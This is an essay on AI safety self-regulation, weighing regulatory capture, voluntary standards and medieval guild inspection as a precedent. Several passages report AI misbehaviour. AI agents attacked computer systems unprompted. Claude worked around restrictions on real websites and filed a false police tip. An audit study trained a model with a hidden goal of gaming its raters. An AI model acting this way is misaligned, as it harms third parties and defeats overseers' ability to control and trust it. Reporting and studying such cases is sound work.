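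Howard argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer required to give that guarantee would have to keep the model itself from the public and offer only a restricted service. The few companies with full access could then use their models to build better ones and increase their lead. A licensing board would decide who could join them, which would give companies a strong reason to try to capture it. Howard wanted governments to regulate risky uses, for instance in medicine, rather than the development of models.

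He argued that developing a model can't be harmful in itself, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026 weakens that argument. AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and rules about how customers use models would probably not have prevented that. His worry about licences has held up better. In the later stage of Hassabis's plan, a frontier model would have to pass the standards body's tests before anyone could deploy it in the American market, which would in effect be a licensing requirement.

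Academics and think tanks have since applied the economists' theories more systematically. The philosopher Thomas Metcalf argued in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI safety regulation has most of the features that make capture likely. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts safety campaigners as Yandle's Baptists, many of them undoubtedly sincere, and the large developers as the bootleggers. It argues that competition gives the developers reason to want the state's protection, because prices for AI of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023 and the technical lead has passed between five or six companies, with about ten more close behind.

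R Street also explains how the developers could get such a rule. Legislators need the developers' expertise to write the rules, and an expert who helps define which companies a rule covers can shift the cost to others. In SAFA's case, the working group planned to write the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. The people with the most to lose may have no say, even in a public consultation, because they have not yet founded the companies that the rule would keep out.

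Aidan Gomez made the most forceful statement of the argument in 2026. He is the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to banks, telecoms companies and defence ministries. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few dominant companies defining them for the whole world while also deciding how fast the technology advances. He called this arrangement a cartel.

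Gomez's main precedent is credit rating. In 1975 the SEC wanted reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital brokers must hold, so it recognised three rating agencies, but it published no criteria for others to qualify. Bond issuers paid for the ratings. Gomez wrote that there were still only three agencies twenty-five years later, although the SEC had recognised several more in the 1980s and early 1990s before mergers brought the number back to three by 2000. The three went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the 2008 crisis. Gomez's point about unpublished criteria stands, and Congress created a formal route for newcomers in 2006.

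His other precedent is the exemption from European competition law that carmakers won in 1985. It let them control who sold and serviced their cars, on the grounds that cars were complex and dangerous machines. The European Commission set stricter terms in 2002, after concluding that the old ones had served competition and buyers poorly.

R Street recommends private governance for AI and cites credit-rating agencies as an example of it working. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because R Street relies on rival assessors competing for a reputation, and the SEC's list protected three agencies from most of that competition. Both arguments suggest that the danger begins when a government recognises one private assessor and gives nobody else a clear way to qualify.

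The word "cartel" covers two different complaints, though, one about labs agreeing to slow down and the other about labs imposing rules on their rivals. If the leading labs agree to slow down, their customers lose, but a smaller rival gains time to catch up. Cohere ought to welcome that, and has reason to object only if the agreement also binds companies that did not make it, or if the labs' standards become a condition of doing business. Customers are the natural opponents of a slowdown, and four consumers sued over the alleged agreement between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reported that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements.

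### Critics with something to sell

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, also oppose the leading labs' plans, though only some of their objections concern barriers to entry. ANI's *Zuckerberg Criticizes AI Rivals for Tight Control* (2026) reports that in July Zuckerberg said developing AI under tight control would mean "abandoning our values" and stifle innovation. In September he wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), also reports that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months for safety reasons, without waiting for others to do the same.

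Huang's position is broader. At a conference in September, he argued that safety is a matter for engineers and that the market already punishes companies for releasing unsafe products (Сизов, *Нам не потрібне регулювання ШІ*, 2026). He told a meeting hosted by King Charles that lawmakers should regulate products (Stanciuc, *Regulate the products*, 2026). He has also said that unsafe labs should be shut down, and pointed to existing civil and criminal liability (Roach, *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'*, 2026).

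All three men have money at stake. Cohere competes with the companies whose standards it attacks, Meta is outside the group that planned SAFA, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI development speeds up. These interests affect how much weight the men's complaints deserve as evidence, but they don't refute the economic argument.

In competition law, a rival's complaint is ambiguous, because a smaller producer will protest whether a rule unfairly shuts it out or is a fair rule that it fails to meet. In the lemons example from the defenders' case, every seller below the floor would have objected to it, yet removing them made the market work. Cohere's opposition suggests that it expects the rules to affect its business. Whether they would do so without good reason depends on what each rule requires and how much risk it removes.

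Meta fits the theory badly. It could spread the cost of an audit over a vast number of users, so a standard that raised costs for small developers should benefit it. One possible explanation is that Meta has long championed open-weight models, whose developers cannot monitor for misuse or withdraw a model after an accident, however much they spend. A standard that required both would therefore work like the coal miners' wage, by making one way of doing business impossible.

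But the leading labs are divided over open weights. In July Huang published a letter supporting open weights, and BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* lists Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, OpenAI and Google among its signatories. Anthropic was the main exception. If two of SAFA's three planners support open weights, at least in public, a plot to exclude them looks less likely. A badly drafted rule could still exclude them by accident.

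Some critics have no commercial stake in the matter. Amina Abdu and Abigail Jacobs, academics writing in a law journal, observed in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* that the companies that create AI also play a key part in designing and marketing the tests used to govern it, which they treated as a shift of power in AI policy. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Law360 summed up the administration's view in October with the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

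Most of these objections, however, are about allowing rivals to coordinate, and a company doesn't need an antitrust exemption to follow a safety standard. There is less independent criticism of the standards themselves as barriers to entry. The plans published so far also partly address that criticism, since both Hassabis's body and FARO would exempt models below the frontier. This is the case in the last row of the table, where the large company pays for the audit and its small rivals do not.

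The exemption protects a small company only while it stays small. A challenger that reaches the frontier has to start paying for compliance just as it begins to threaten the leaders, usually with far fewer sales to spread the cost over. Customers can also extend a rule beyond its legal scope. If banks decided to buy only models with a SAFA assessment, Cohere would need one regardless of the threshold, and it would need to know how to get one. Gomez's story of the rating agencies is most relevant to this situation.

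The critics' alternatives to the labs' standards also matter. In a call with Trump in August, Zuckerberg argued that appointees to a national AI regulator should share the president's light-touch approach, but did not ask him to drop the idea of a regulator, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). In October Ro Khanna, the Democrat who represents Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote that Zuckerberg had drafted and circulated the voluntary AI pledge that Trump was promoting, and complained that it had no penalties or timeline (Khanna 2026). A pledge like that keeps no rival out because it imposes no burden on anyone, and for the same reason it is unlikely to make any model safer.

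## The case that producers' own standards bind nobody and delay public rules

A standard that binds nobody can still benefit the companies that adopt it if it persuades a government not to regulate them. Epstein and Ogilvie disagreed about whom guild rules served, but both assumed the rules were binding. Some critics of AI standards doubt that the companies' rules are. They think these rules may be too weak to make models safer or to keep anyone out of the market, and that their main effect is to delay a law.

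These critics can point to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading American AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 at a lunch with President Trump. Austin (2026) explained in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that the Accord is voluntary and only "morally binding", and that the companies will meet regularly under it to set safety standards. Trump called it "almost a constitution", according to *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an October Associated Press story published by KQED. The story's reporter judged that the United States was further from governing AI than it had been a few years earlier.

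### The weakest standard that prevents a law

The economic theory behind this view comes from research on pollution. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) compares the cost of getting a law passed with the cost of entering a market. People who want a law have to organise, learn the subject and lobby legislators. An incumbent firm usually deters a new competitor by making entry less profitable, but a polluter can deter campaigners by making them better off. It cuts pollution voluntarily until the further cut that a law would bring is no longer worth a campaign.

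Suppose the strictness of a safety rule runs from 0 to 10, and each point is worth 10 to the public and costs the industry 6. A campaign would cost the public 30 and would certainly produce a law of strictness 8. The law is worth 80, so the public would gain 50 overall. If the companies adopt a voluntary standard of strictness 5, the public gets 50 without a campaign and has no reason to start one. The companies pay 30 instead of the 48 they would pay under the law. They gain nothing by going above 5, and at 4 the public would campaign.

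When the threat of public rules is weaker, a weaker voluntary standard is enough to prevent them. The table assumes that a failed campaign leaves the voluntary standard in place.

| Cost of a campaign | Chance that it wins | Weakest standard that prevents it | Public's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Certain | 5 | 50 |
| 30 | 3 in 4 | 4 | 40 |
| 30 | 1 in 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 60 | Certain | 2 | 20 |
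| 80 or more | Certain | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, self-regulation hurts nobody, because the public has 50 either way and the companies save 18. Maxwell and his co-authors set out conditions under which voluntary action leaves nobody worse off, so their theory alone is not an argument against it. The lower rows are more worrying, because there companies have a reason to make campaigns more expensive or less likely to succeed.

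The example also assumes that the companies do what they promise. If the public believes the standard is 5 and the companies deliver 2, nobody campaigns and the public gets 20. Outsiders can measure pollution, but they can't easily tell how carefully a lab has tested a model. And once the campaigners have disbanded, the companies can relax the standard, knowing that a new campaign would cost another 30.

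Maxwell and colleagues used American data on toxic chemical releases, with the membership of conservation groups as a measure of the threat of regulation. They found that companies cut their releases more where the threat had grown. This is good evidence that companies respond to pressure, but weaker evidence that they were trying to stop a law. Innes and Sam (2008) listed other reasons to cut pollution voluntarily, including fear of boycotts, future liability and frequent inspections, and a large conservation movement could plausibly increase all of these.

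In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz used experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether voluntary action reduces the demand for law. Learning about fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. What people say in an experiment may not match how a legislature votes, but activists and officials, who ought to know better than most voters how modest such programmes are, reacted in the same way.

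### What AI policy experts feared

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely about regulatory capture. Most feared that it would lead to too little regulation, whereas the usual complaint is that big companies want too much.

Wei held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, including four from European or British organisations. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. Wei showed them a table of ways industries influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. The team then sorted the answers by type, and two members coded the transcripts independently.

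| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding researchers or giving them access to computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding information or releasing only the favourable part |
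| Status | 7 | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Influence over what the press reports |

Most interviewees worried that regulatory capture would produce weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said developers had no market to protect because they had not yet turned their products into a successful business. That reason no longer holds. The other said barriers to entry hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. That point still has some force, because a company that can pay for the training can probably pay for an audit.

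The interviewees also worried that companies' own standards, such as Anthropic's framework and the pledges companies made at the White House in 2023, could set the agenda for later regulation. Only one interviewee suggested that some companies might be deliberately delaying the work of standards bodies. In the pollution model's terms, agenda-setting lowers a campaign's chance of success, for instance when companies tell legislators that rules would let China win the AI race. Withholding information makes the campaign more expensive.

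Seventeen interviews, some with people the team already knew or heard of through contacts, can't show how common any of this is. They record what informed outsiders feared, and most of the interviewees did not think industry had already captured American AI policy.

### Wheeler and the objection to self-policing

Writing for the Brookings Institution, Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, has repeatedly argued against self-policing. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (September 2026), he argued that the labs' decisions must serve the public interest and that the industry's own rules will not ensure this. He objects to who has the power to write the rules as well as to how strict they are. Wheeler and Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, had already criticised the Trump administration's AI policy framework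 for worrying about outcomes while ignoring who controls them. "Power does not regulate itself," they wrote. A company can rewrite its own rules, so even a strict rule may last only as long as it suits the company.

But some critics would let the companies help draft the standards. At a meeting in Évian in June 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body to the G7 leaders. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised them to accept, provided that governments and civil society joined the process and that the results were enforceable. The commentary called a standard without enforcement "only a suggestion".

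Its precedents were the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce, and the Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering. The task force cannot make law, but it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks elsewhere become wary of dealing with them. A formally voluntary standard can therefore bind if somebody outside the industry imposes consequences for ignoring it.

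The commentary also warned that a process confined to technical questions would let governments appear to be acting. In the pollution model, companies only have to satisfy the public. But a weak standard also suits legislators who would rather avoid a hard vote, and then nobody involved has much reason to ask whether it works.

Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, dismissed the Accord in October and called self-regulation by big tech companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, accepts that the labs' expertise should inform federal rules but says that those who might benefit from weak oversight should not write them. It also accuses developers of backsliding on safety commitments over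 the past year. Graham Steele (2026), drawing on past financial crises in an article for the Roosevelt Institute, accepts a role for self-regulatory bodies in governing AI as long as they are never the whole system. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) called for the Accord to have binding enforcement or federal oversight.

Most of these critics, though not Khan, would let producers help draft the standards. They object when nobody can overrule the producers afterwards, as in the plan for SAFA.

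### When the alternative is nothing

Defenders of voluntary standards reply that critics are comparing those standards with a good law that nobody is about to pass, and in the United States this is a strong reply. Koonin, in a paper for the Hoover Institution, noted that Trump's executive order of June 2026 expressly ruled out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing, and that the president had withdrawn a more ambitious draft. In September, ABC News reported in *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) that executives were asking for rules but neither Trump nor Congress was hurrying to write them. *Governing AI Without Agencies* argues that the courts have weakened federal agencies so much that industry self-regulation will be a main way of governing AI in the near term. On this view, a body that can conduct audits and withhold certification is worth having even if Congress does nothing.

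The pollution model partly supports the reply. In the last row of the table, winning a law costs more than the law is worth, so the companies could offer nothing, and anything they do offer is a gain. For a time, the federal government even discouraged strict standards. Austin recounts that before the Accord, Trump threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow development, so a company that adopted a strict standard in September was not giving in to federal pressure.

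Voluntary rules can also be written into later law. California's SB 53 made it a legal duty to publish and follow a safety framework, a kind of document that companies had invented two years before Newsom signed the bill. Similarly, American utilities founded a voluntary reliability council in 1968, after a blackout across the north-east, and Congress provided for enforceable standards in 2005, after another blackout. CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, proposed a similar path for AI because it believed a self-regulatory body could win support in Washington where a bill like California's original one could not.

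In the meantime, the FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers. Tech Policy Press's *Three reasons the White House AI commitments are a game changer* made this point about the 2023 pledges, noting that the agency can check a company's conduct against its public promise to test models. The morning after the Accord, the FTC's chairman revealed that the agency was already investigating several of the signatories.

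But the same examples show how slow the path can be. Nearly forty years passed between the two electricity dates. The companies' 2023 pledges were to last until regulations "covering substantially the same issues" came into force, as Tech Policy Press's *How tech companies can make recent AI commitments count* reported, and more than three years later Congress had passed no such law. Zakrzewski and Tiku reported in *AI companies form new safety body, while Congress plays catch up* that the Frontier Model Forum was founded the same month as the pledges, when policymakers were still debating whether the country needed an AI regulator. Anyone who defended the pledges as a temporary measure has to explain why they have lasted so long, though the timing doesn't prove that the companies meant to delay a law.

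A law that adopts standards written by the industry may be as weak as those standards. Companies write their own frameworks under SB 53, so the law makes their promises more reliable but not necessarily stricter. A company might even respond by promising less.

### Two suspicions that predict different things

Innes and Sam compare two self-interested reasons a company may have for restraining itself voluntarily. It may want to discourage tighter rules, or to encourage tighter rules that raise its rivals' costs. Critics of the AI companies often accuse them of both motives at once, but the two imply different behaviour.

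| | If the aim is to forestall a law | If the aim is to shut out rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness | Close to what the members already do | Costly, especially in fixed costs |
| Membership | As wide as possible | Narrow, though the rule reaches outsiders |
| Enforcement | Little or none | A law, or customers who insist on compliance |
| When the threat of a law fades | Members relax the standard | Members go on seeking a binding rule |
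| Small companies | Welcome the standard or ignore it | Object to it |

Membership is the most useful of these tests. A group that wants to collect rents prefers to share them among few members. A group that wants to head off a law needs nearly every company to join, because an accident at a company that stayed out could revive the campaign for the law, and because the experiments found that programmes reassure people most when the whole industry joins. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is an example of this second kind, since its trade association defended it partly as a way to avoid government intervention, according to Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*.

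The Accord belongs in the first column. It has no penalties, and the Associated Press found start-up founders and venture capitalists delighted with the White House's approach. They are unlikely to have welcomed a rule that was about to shut them out. The Frontier Model Forum looks similar, since it soon admitted Amazon and Meta alongside its four founders and has no power to punish its members.

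The companies' federal plans don't fit the first column well. Google and Hassabis both proposed standards that would eventually bind, when Congress was threatening very little. A company that only wanted to avoid a law would have kept quiet. But the government had other ways to interfere. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls and forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, according to Lawfare. The government has since lifted both restrictions. Companies might well prefer a predictable regulator to that kind of intervention, and a single national or international rule to many local ones. Amodei urged the leaders in Évian to "resist the temptation to splinter".

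SAFA has features of both columns. Leaving Meta and many open-weight developers out of the first round suggests a narrow club. But the reported plan includes no penalties, and without a way to punish its members, the group will struggle to exclude anyone else. Its benchmarks will be better evidence than its membership list. If they require no more than the three companies already do, and the group then invites everyone to join, the suspicion of delay becomes more plausible. If the tests are expensive and governments or large customers begin to require them, Cohere's complaint looks stronger.

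Wei and colleagues interviewed a former congressional staffer who said that large companies may want the law to copy their existing practices, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. Such a law could raise the standards of a careless rival, but it would not make the leading labs' own models any safer.

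## Quality: whether producers' inspection catches bad work

Producers' standards improve quality only if someone finds bad work and acts on it. The lemons example assumed an inspector who made no mistakes and had no ties to the sellers. Guild inspectors were masters of the same trade who checked their neighbours' goods, and many of their account books and court records survive. AI companies have tested their models against published promises only since 2023, so there is much less evidence about them.

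### How guild inspection worked

In an ordinance of 1348, London's pewterers, who made cups, plates and pots, set the proportion of copper to tin, banned vessels of lead or false alloy, and chose three or four of the "most true and cunning" members to oversee everybody's metal and workmanship. Makers forfeited the metal for a first offence. For a second, the mayor and aldermen also punished them, and for a third they were expelled. *Brand Names Before the Industrial Revolution* (Richardson 2008) presents these rules as typical of English guilds.

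The searchers then went into the workshops. At a goldsmith's they looked for piles of base metal. At a tanner's they looked for heated vats, because heat could shorten a nine-month process to six weeks and yield leather that looked sound but later cracked. Many guilds banned work after dark, and many made members set up shop in the same neighbourhood, where they could watch each other.

Guild officers checked finished goods separately. A searcher rubbed a piece of gold on a touchstone, a fine-grained black rock, and compared the streak with those left by alloys of known purity. From 1478 London silver also carried a letter for the year, so that anyone who found a substandard piece could trace it to the officers who had passed it. Weavers took their cloth to a sealing counter, where officers measured it, inspected it and attached the guild's seal. In many places it was illegal to sell cloth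 without the seal.

### The worsted weavers of Württemberg

Evidence of what guild inspectors did is rarer than ordinances showing what guilds promised. The fullest evidence comes from Wildberg, a Black Forest district where villagers wove worsteds, a light woollen cloth, for export. The weavers' guild there kept annual accounts of its fines, which survive for 1598 to 1647 and 1666 to 1760. *Guilds, efficiency, and social capital* (Ogilvie, 2004) sorted 632 offences from these accounts by type.

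| Offence | Fines | Share of all fines | Average fine (Gulden) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad quality | 357 | 56% | 0.36 |
| Dishonouring the guild or its solidarity | 93 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Infringing the guild's monopoly | 84 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Breaking the rules on sealing | 69 | 11% | 0.56 |
| Breaking the rules on labour | 20 | 3% | 0.96 |
| Exceeding output limits | 9 | 1% | 0.94 |

Bad quality was the guild's most common reason for imposing fines, accounting for about 70% of them before 1700 and about 40% afterwards. But the guild punished it lightly, with an average fine of 0.36 Gulden, compared with 0.59 for all other offences. Quality was less prominent in the written rules than in the fines. Between 12% and 35% of the articles in three ordinances that governed the region's weavers dealt with it, and those mostly set the legal dimensions of a cloth.

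A fine of 0.36 Gulden was about three days' earnings for a weaver. If loose weaving saved half a day's work on each cloth, a fine of that size would deter it only if the officers caught more than one bad cloth in six. Nobody knows whether they did, because the books record fines but not the number of cloths inspected. The 357 fines come to two or three a year for the whole district, which may mean that most of the cloth was good or that most of the bad cloth got through. Losing the sale of a rejected cloth would also have hurt a weaver far more than the fine, so low fines alone don't prove that the inspection was weak.

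The merchants who bought the cloth thought bad work was getting past the guild's inspection. They tried to set up their own inspections as early as 1642. In 1686 one of them travelled to Wildberg to measure the guild's sealing counter, which he suspected was too short. Merchants later regularly inspected the seal and the workshops, and in 1777 they were still complaining to the local court about how the guild ran the counter. Buyers have their own reasons to criticize goods they are about to pay for, but these merchants also took the trouble to do their own checks.

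Some of the weavers agreed with them. In 1660 one sealer asked to give up the job because the sealing was done very badly and "when one says anything about it one incurs great enmity". The office rotated among the masters every two years by seniority, so that each could have a turn collecting the sealing fees. An inspector had little time to become good at the job and good reason not to offend the man who would inspect him next. Gera, a worsted town in Thuringia, tried to solve the problem by hiding each weaver's identity from the inspectors, but by the later seventeenth century exporters there were widely ignoring the seal.

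Inspectors could also be strict with the wrong producer. In 1661 the Wildberg sealers refused to seal Jacob Zeyher's cloth, calling it terrible and complaining that he injured the craft by selling it very cheaply. Zeyher replied that his customers in Offenburg wanted it that way. He may have been cheating them, or the sealers may have been protecting weavers who charged more. Ogilvie describes guild inspection generally as a pass-fail system, which left poor customers to choose between a quality they couldn't afford and an illegal purchase.

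Several of the guild's other rules made the cloth worse. The guild capped the profit on raw wool, so dealers supplied poor wool and sorted it carelessly. It capped spinners' pay per pound whatever the fineness of the yarn, so they spun fast and coarsely. Weavers had to sell fixed quantities at fixed prices to one association of merchants. The association had to take each weaver's quota whether the cloth was good or bad, so a careful weaver earned no more than a careless one.

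### Whether Württemberg was typical

Epstein argued that Württemberg was untypical partly because its weavers were scattered through the countryside and made cheap cloth, which was bound to make inspection hard. He also read the many fines for bad quality as a sign that the guild took quality seriously.

Ogilvie, in *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, replied that weavers headed between 26% and 43% of the households in these communities and that guild officers lived among them, so inspectors did not have to travel far. She took the fines as evidence that inspection was failing, since a guild that fines the same offence for 150 years has not stopped it. The London companies look similar, and often settled even deliberate falsification with an apology or a small fine. In the early seventeenth century, 30% of the members of the Apothecaries' and Stationers' companies broke an ordinance, though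 not always one about quality.

Epstein's point about the fines is weaker than Ogilvie's, because a guild's count of fines doesn't show whether it was vigilant or ineffectual. His point about typicality is better, and Ogilvie answered it by comparing twelve worsted industries. In four of them (Württemberg, Gera, York and Valenciennes), guild inspection failed. York's searchers sold unsealed coverlets themselves, and inspectors in Valenciennes grew careless once they had bought their offices. The other eight maintained acceptable quality with weak guilds or none. Hondschoote in Flanders, the trade's first great success, lacked even minimal controls until 1534 and got full ones only after its best years had passed. In the West Riding of Yorkshire, merchants checked cheap cloth as they bought it, and the region built the most successful worsted industry in eighteenth-century Europe.

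*Information asymmetries and craft guilds in pre-modern markets*, a study of quality disputes in early modern Italy, also supports Ogilvie's view. It covers a high-quality urban textile industry, the kind Epstein thought she had neglected. It found that private arrangements between buyers and sellers, with fair penalties, kept quality up. Guild quality rules generally did harm, because entrenched groups could use them against competitors.

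These are all textiles, however, and an experienced cloth merchant can find many of the faults before he pays. Guild inspectors were more useful for goods whose faults buyers could not detect. A pewterer could cut his costs by up to a fifth by adding lead, and the cup looked the same until the lead leached into a drink. Richardson's case for the guilds is strongest here. By the second half of the fourteenth century, London pewter had a reputation across Europe for containing little lead, and it sold at a high price. Modern tests of surviving pieces confirm that it contained less lead than its competitors' wares. These tests are better evidence than any ordinance because anyone can repeat them.

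Richardson argues that guilds built such reputations by inspecting their members' work and giving it a recognisable feature that outsiders would find expensive to copy, such as an unusual weave or the note a pewter dish made when tapped with a spoon. Buyers then asked for the goods by the town's name. The length and width of a cloth could identify its town because they depended on the size of the looms and tubs used to make it. When the merchants of Douai asked the king of England to admit cloth of their usual measure, they argued that the measure worked as a trademark and that re-equipping would be ruinous.

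He also cites prices from 1408 and 1409, when the English royal wardrobe bought dyed broadcloths of identical size from several towns for between £6 and £10.50 apiece. The clerks recorded no difference between the cloths except the town. But they may not have recorded every visible difference, and buyers would pay more for visibly finer wool whatever the town's reputation. A town's name could also indicate its water, wool or skilled workers, none of which required a guild. Hondschoote sold its cloth all over Europe without guild inspection.

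The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Richardson's guilds date mostly from the thirteenth to the sixteenth centuries and competed for customers with guilds in other towns. Wildberg's weavers sold to a single association at a fixed price, so neither they nor their officers lost sales when the seal was unreliable. Inspection by fellow producers seems to have worked best where the whole group lost money on bad work and outsiders could eventually measure quality. Those conditions were far from universal even among guilds, and the merchants, towns and princes who ran their own inspections evidently didn't rely on them.

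### How far AI companies keep their promises

Several groups have scored AI companies' safety promises, but most of the scores measure what the companies have written or disclosed rather than how safe their AI systems are.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares twelve companies' frontier safety frameworks and shows how much they have in common. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) grades such frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. No company scored above 35%, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52%. Almost none had stated in numbers how much risk it would accept, or said which capabilities would make it stop development.

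*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what companies do. It uses a detailed rubric based on the eight promises of 2023 to score all sixteen signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about keeping them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for caution over advanced AI, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, in which a panel of outside experts gives companies letter grades.

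| Assessment | Who was assessed | Basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues, December 2025 | 12 frameworks | 65 criteria for managing risk | 8% to 35% |
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | 16 signatories of the 2023 commitments | Public disclosures, by promise | Average 52%; highest 83% (OpenAI) |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | 8 companies | 35 indicators, graded by experts | C+ for Anthropic and OpenAI, C for Google DeepMind, D or lower for the rest |

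Companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to run the model. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero, meaning they had published nothing that met the rubric. They may still guard their weights well, and some secrecy about security is sensible. But customers and governments can't tell a careful company from a careless one by reading what it publishes, which is the problem the promises were supposed to solve.

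The evidence on what companies do is mostly individual cases, some of them to the companies' credit. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter protections its framework required for models able to help with biological weapons, although it had not established that the model had crossed that threshold. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. Both companies accepted extra costs and some customer irritation because of rules they had written themselves.

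In other cases, companies missed their own commitments or were accused of breaking them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later, and sixty British legislators accused the company of breaking its international commitments. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished framework and published one in August. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework called for. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Guild members could have taken a dispute like this to the town court, but until SB 53 took effect in 2026, no American law required a company to follow its framework.

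Companies can also change their own rules. Anthropic's original framework committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed that commitment, arguing that the world might end up less safe if one careful developer paused while others went ahead. It said it would instead publish regular reports on the risks of its models. This is a serious argument, and outsiders may learn more from the reports than they did from the commitment. But Anthropic removed the commitment that would have been most expensive to keep. A company can't break a commitment it has removed, so a clean compliance record means little unless somebody also tracks changes to the text. SB 53 requires a company to publish a changed framework within 30 days and give its reasons, but it doesn't stop the company from weakening the framework.

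Anthropic gave unusually candid evidence about its own inspection in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), which reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

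In one of these cases, in July, the Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune and The Business Times. The company did find the problem and publish an embarrassing account of it, which is more than most guild sealers did. But its inspection was slow, and some of the actions took place during the tests. Testing a model with internet access can itself harm strangers, a risk that did not arise when a guild searcher scraped a pewter dish to inspect it.

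### What outside testers can see

Guild merchants could remeasure a cloth after the sealers had passed it, but outsiders who test an AI model depend much more on the company's help. For its report on GPT-5 (August 2025), METR had conversations with the model, but it also relied on OpenAI for access to the model's reasoning traces (the working it writes out before answering) and for answers to a list of questions about its training. METR's finding that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe rested partly on those answers, which METR could not independently check. OpenAI also reviewed the report before METR published it.

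Time also limits what testers can do. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut some testers' time with new models from months to days, and that some tests used earlier versions than the one the company released. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient and the versions were basically identical. If they weren't, the test results might not apply to the released version.

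An experiment at Anthropic gives the best indication of how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model with the hidden goal of getting high ratings from the systems used to score its answers, even where that made the answers worse. They then gave it to four teams who didn't know what was wrong with it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer does, and failed. The trial was small, with four teams and one planted fault, but the experimenters knew there was something to find, and the guild records lack evidence of this kind.

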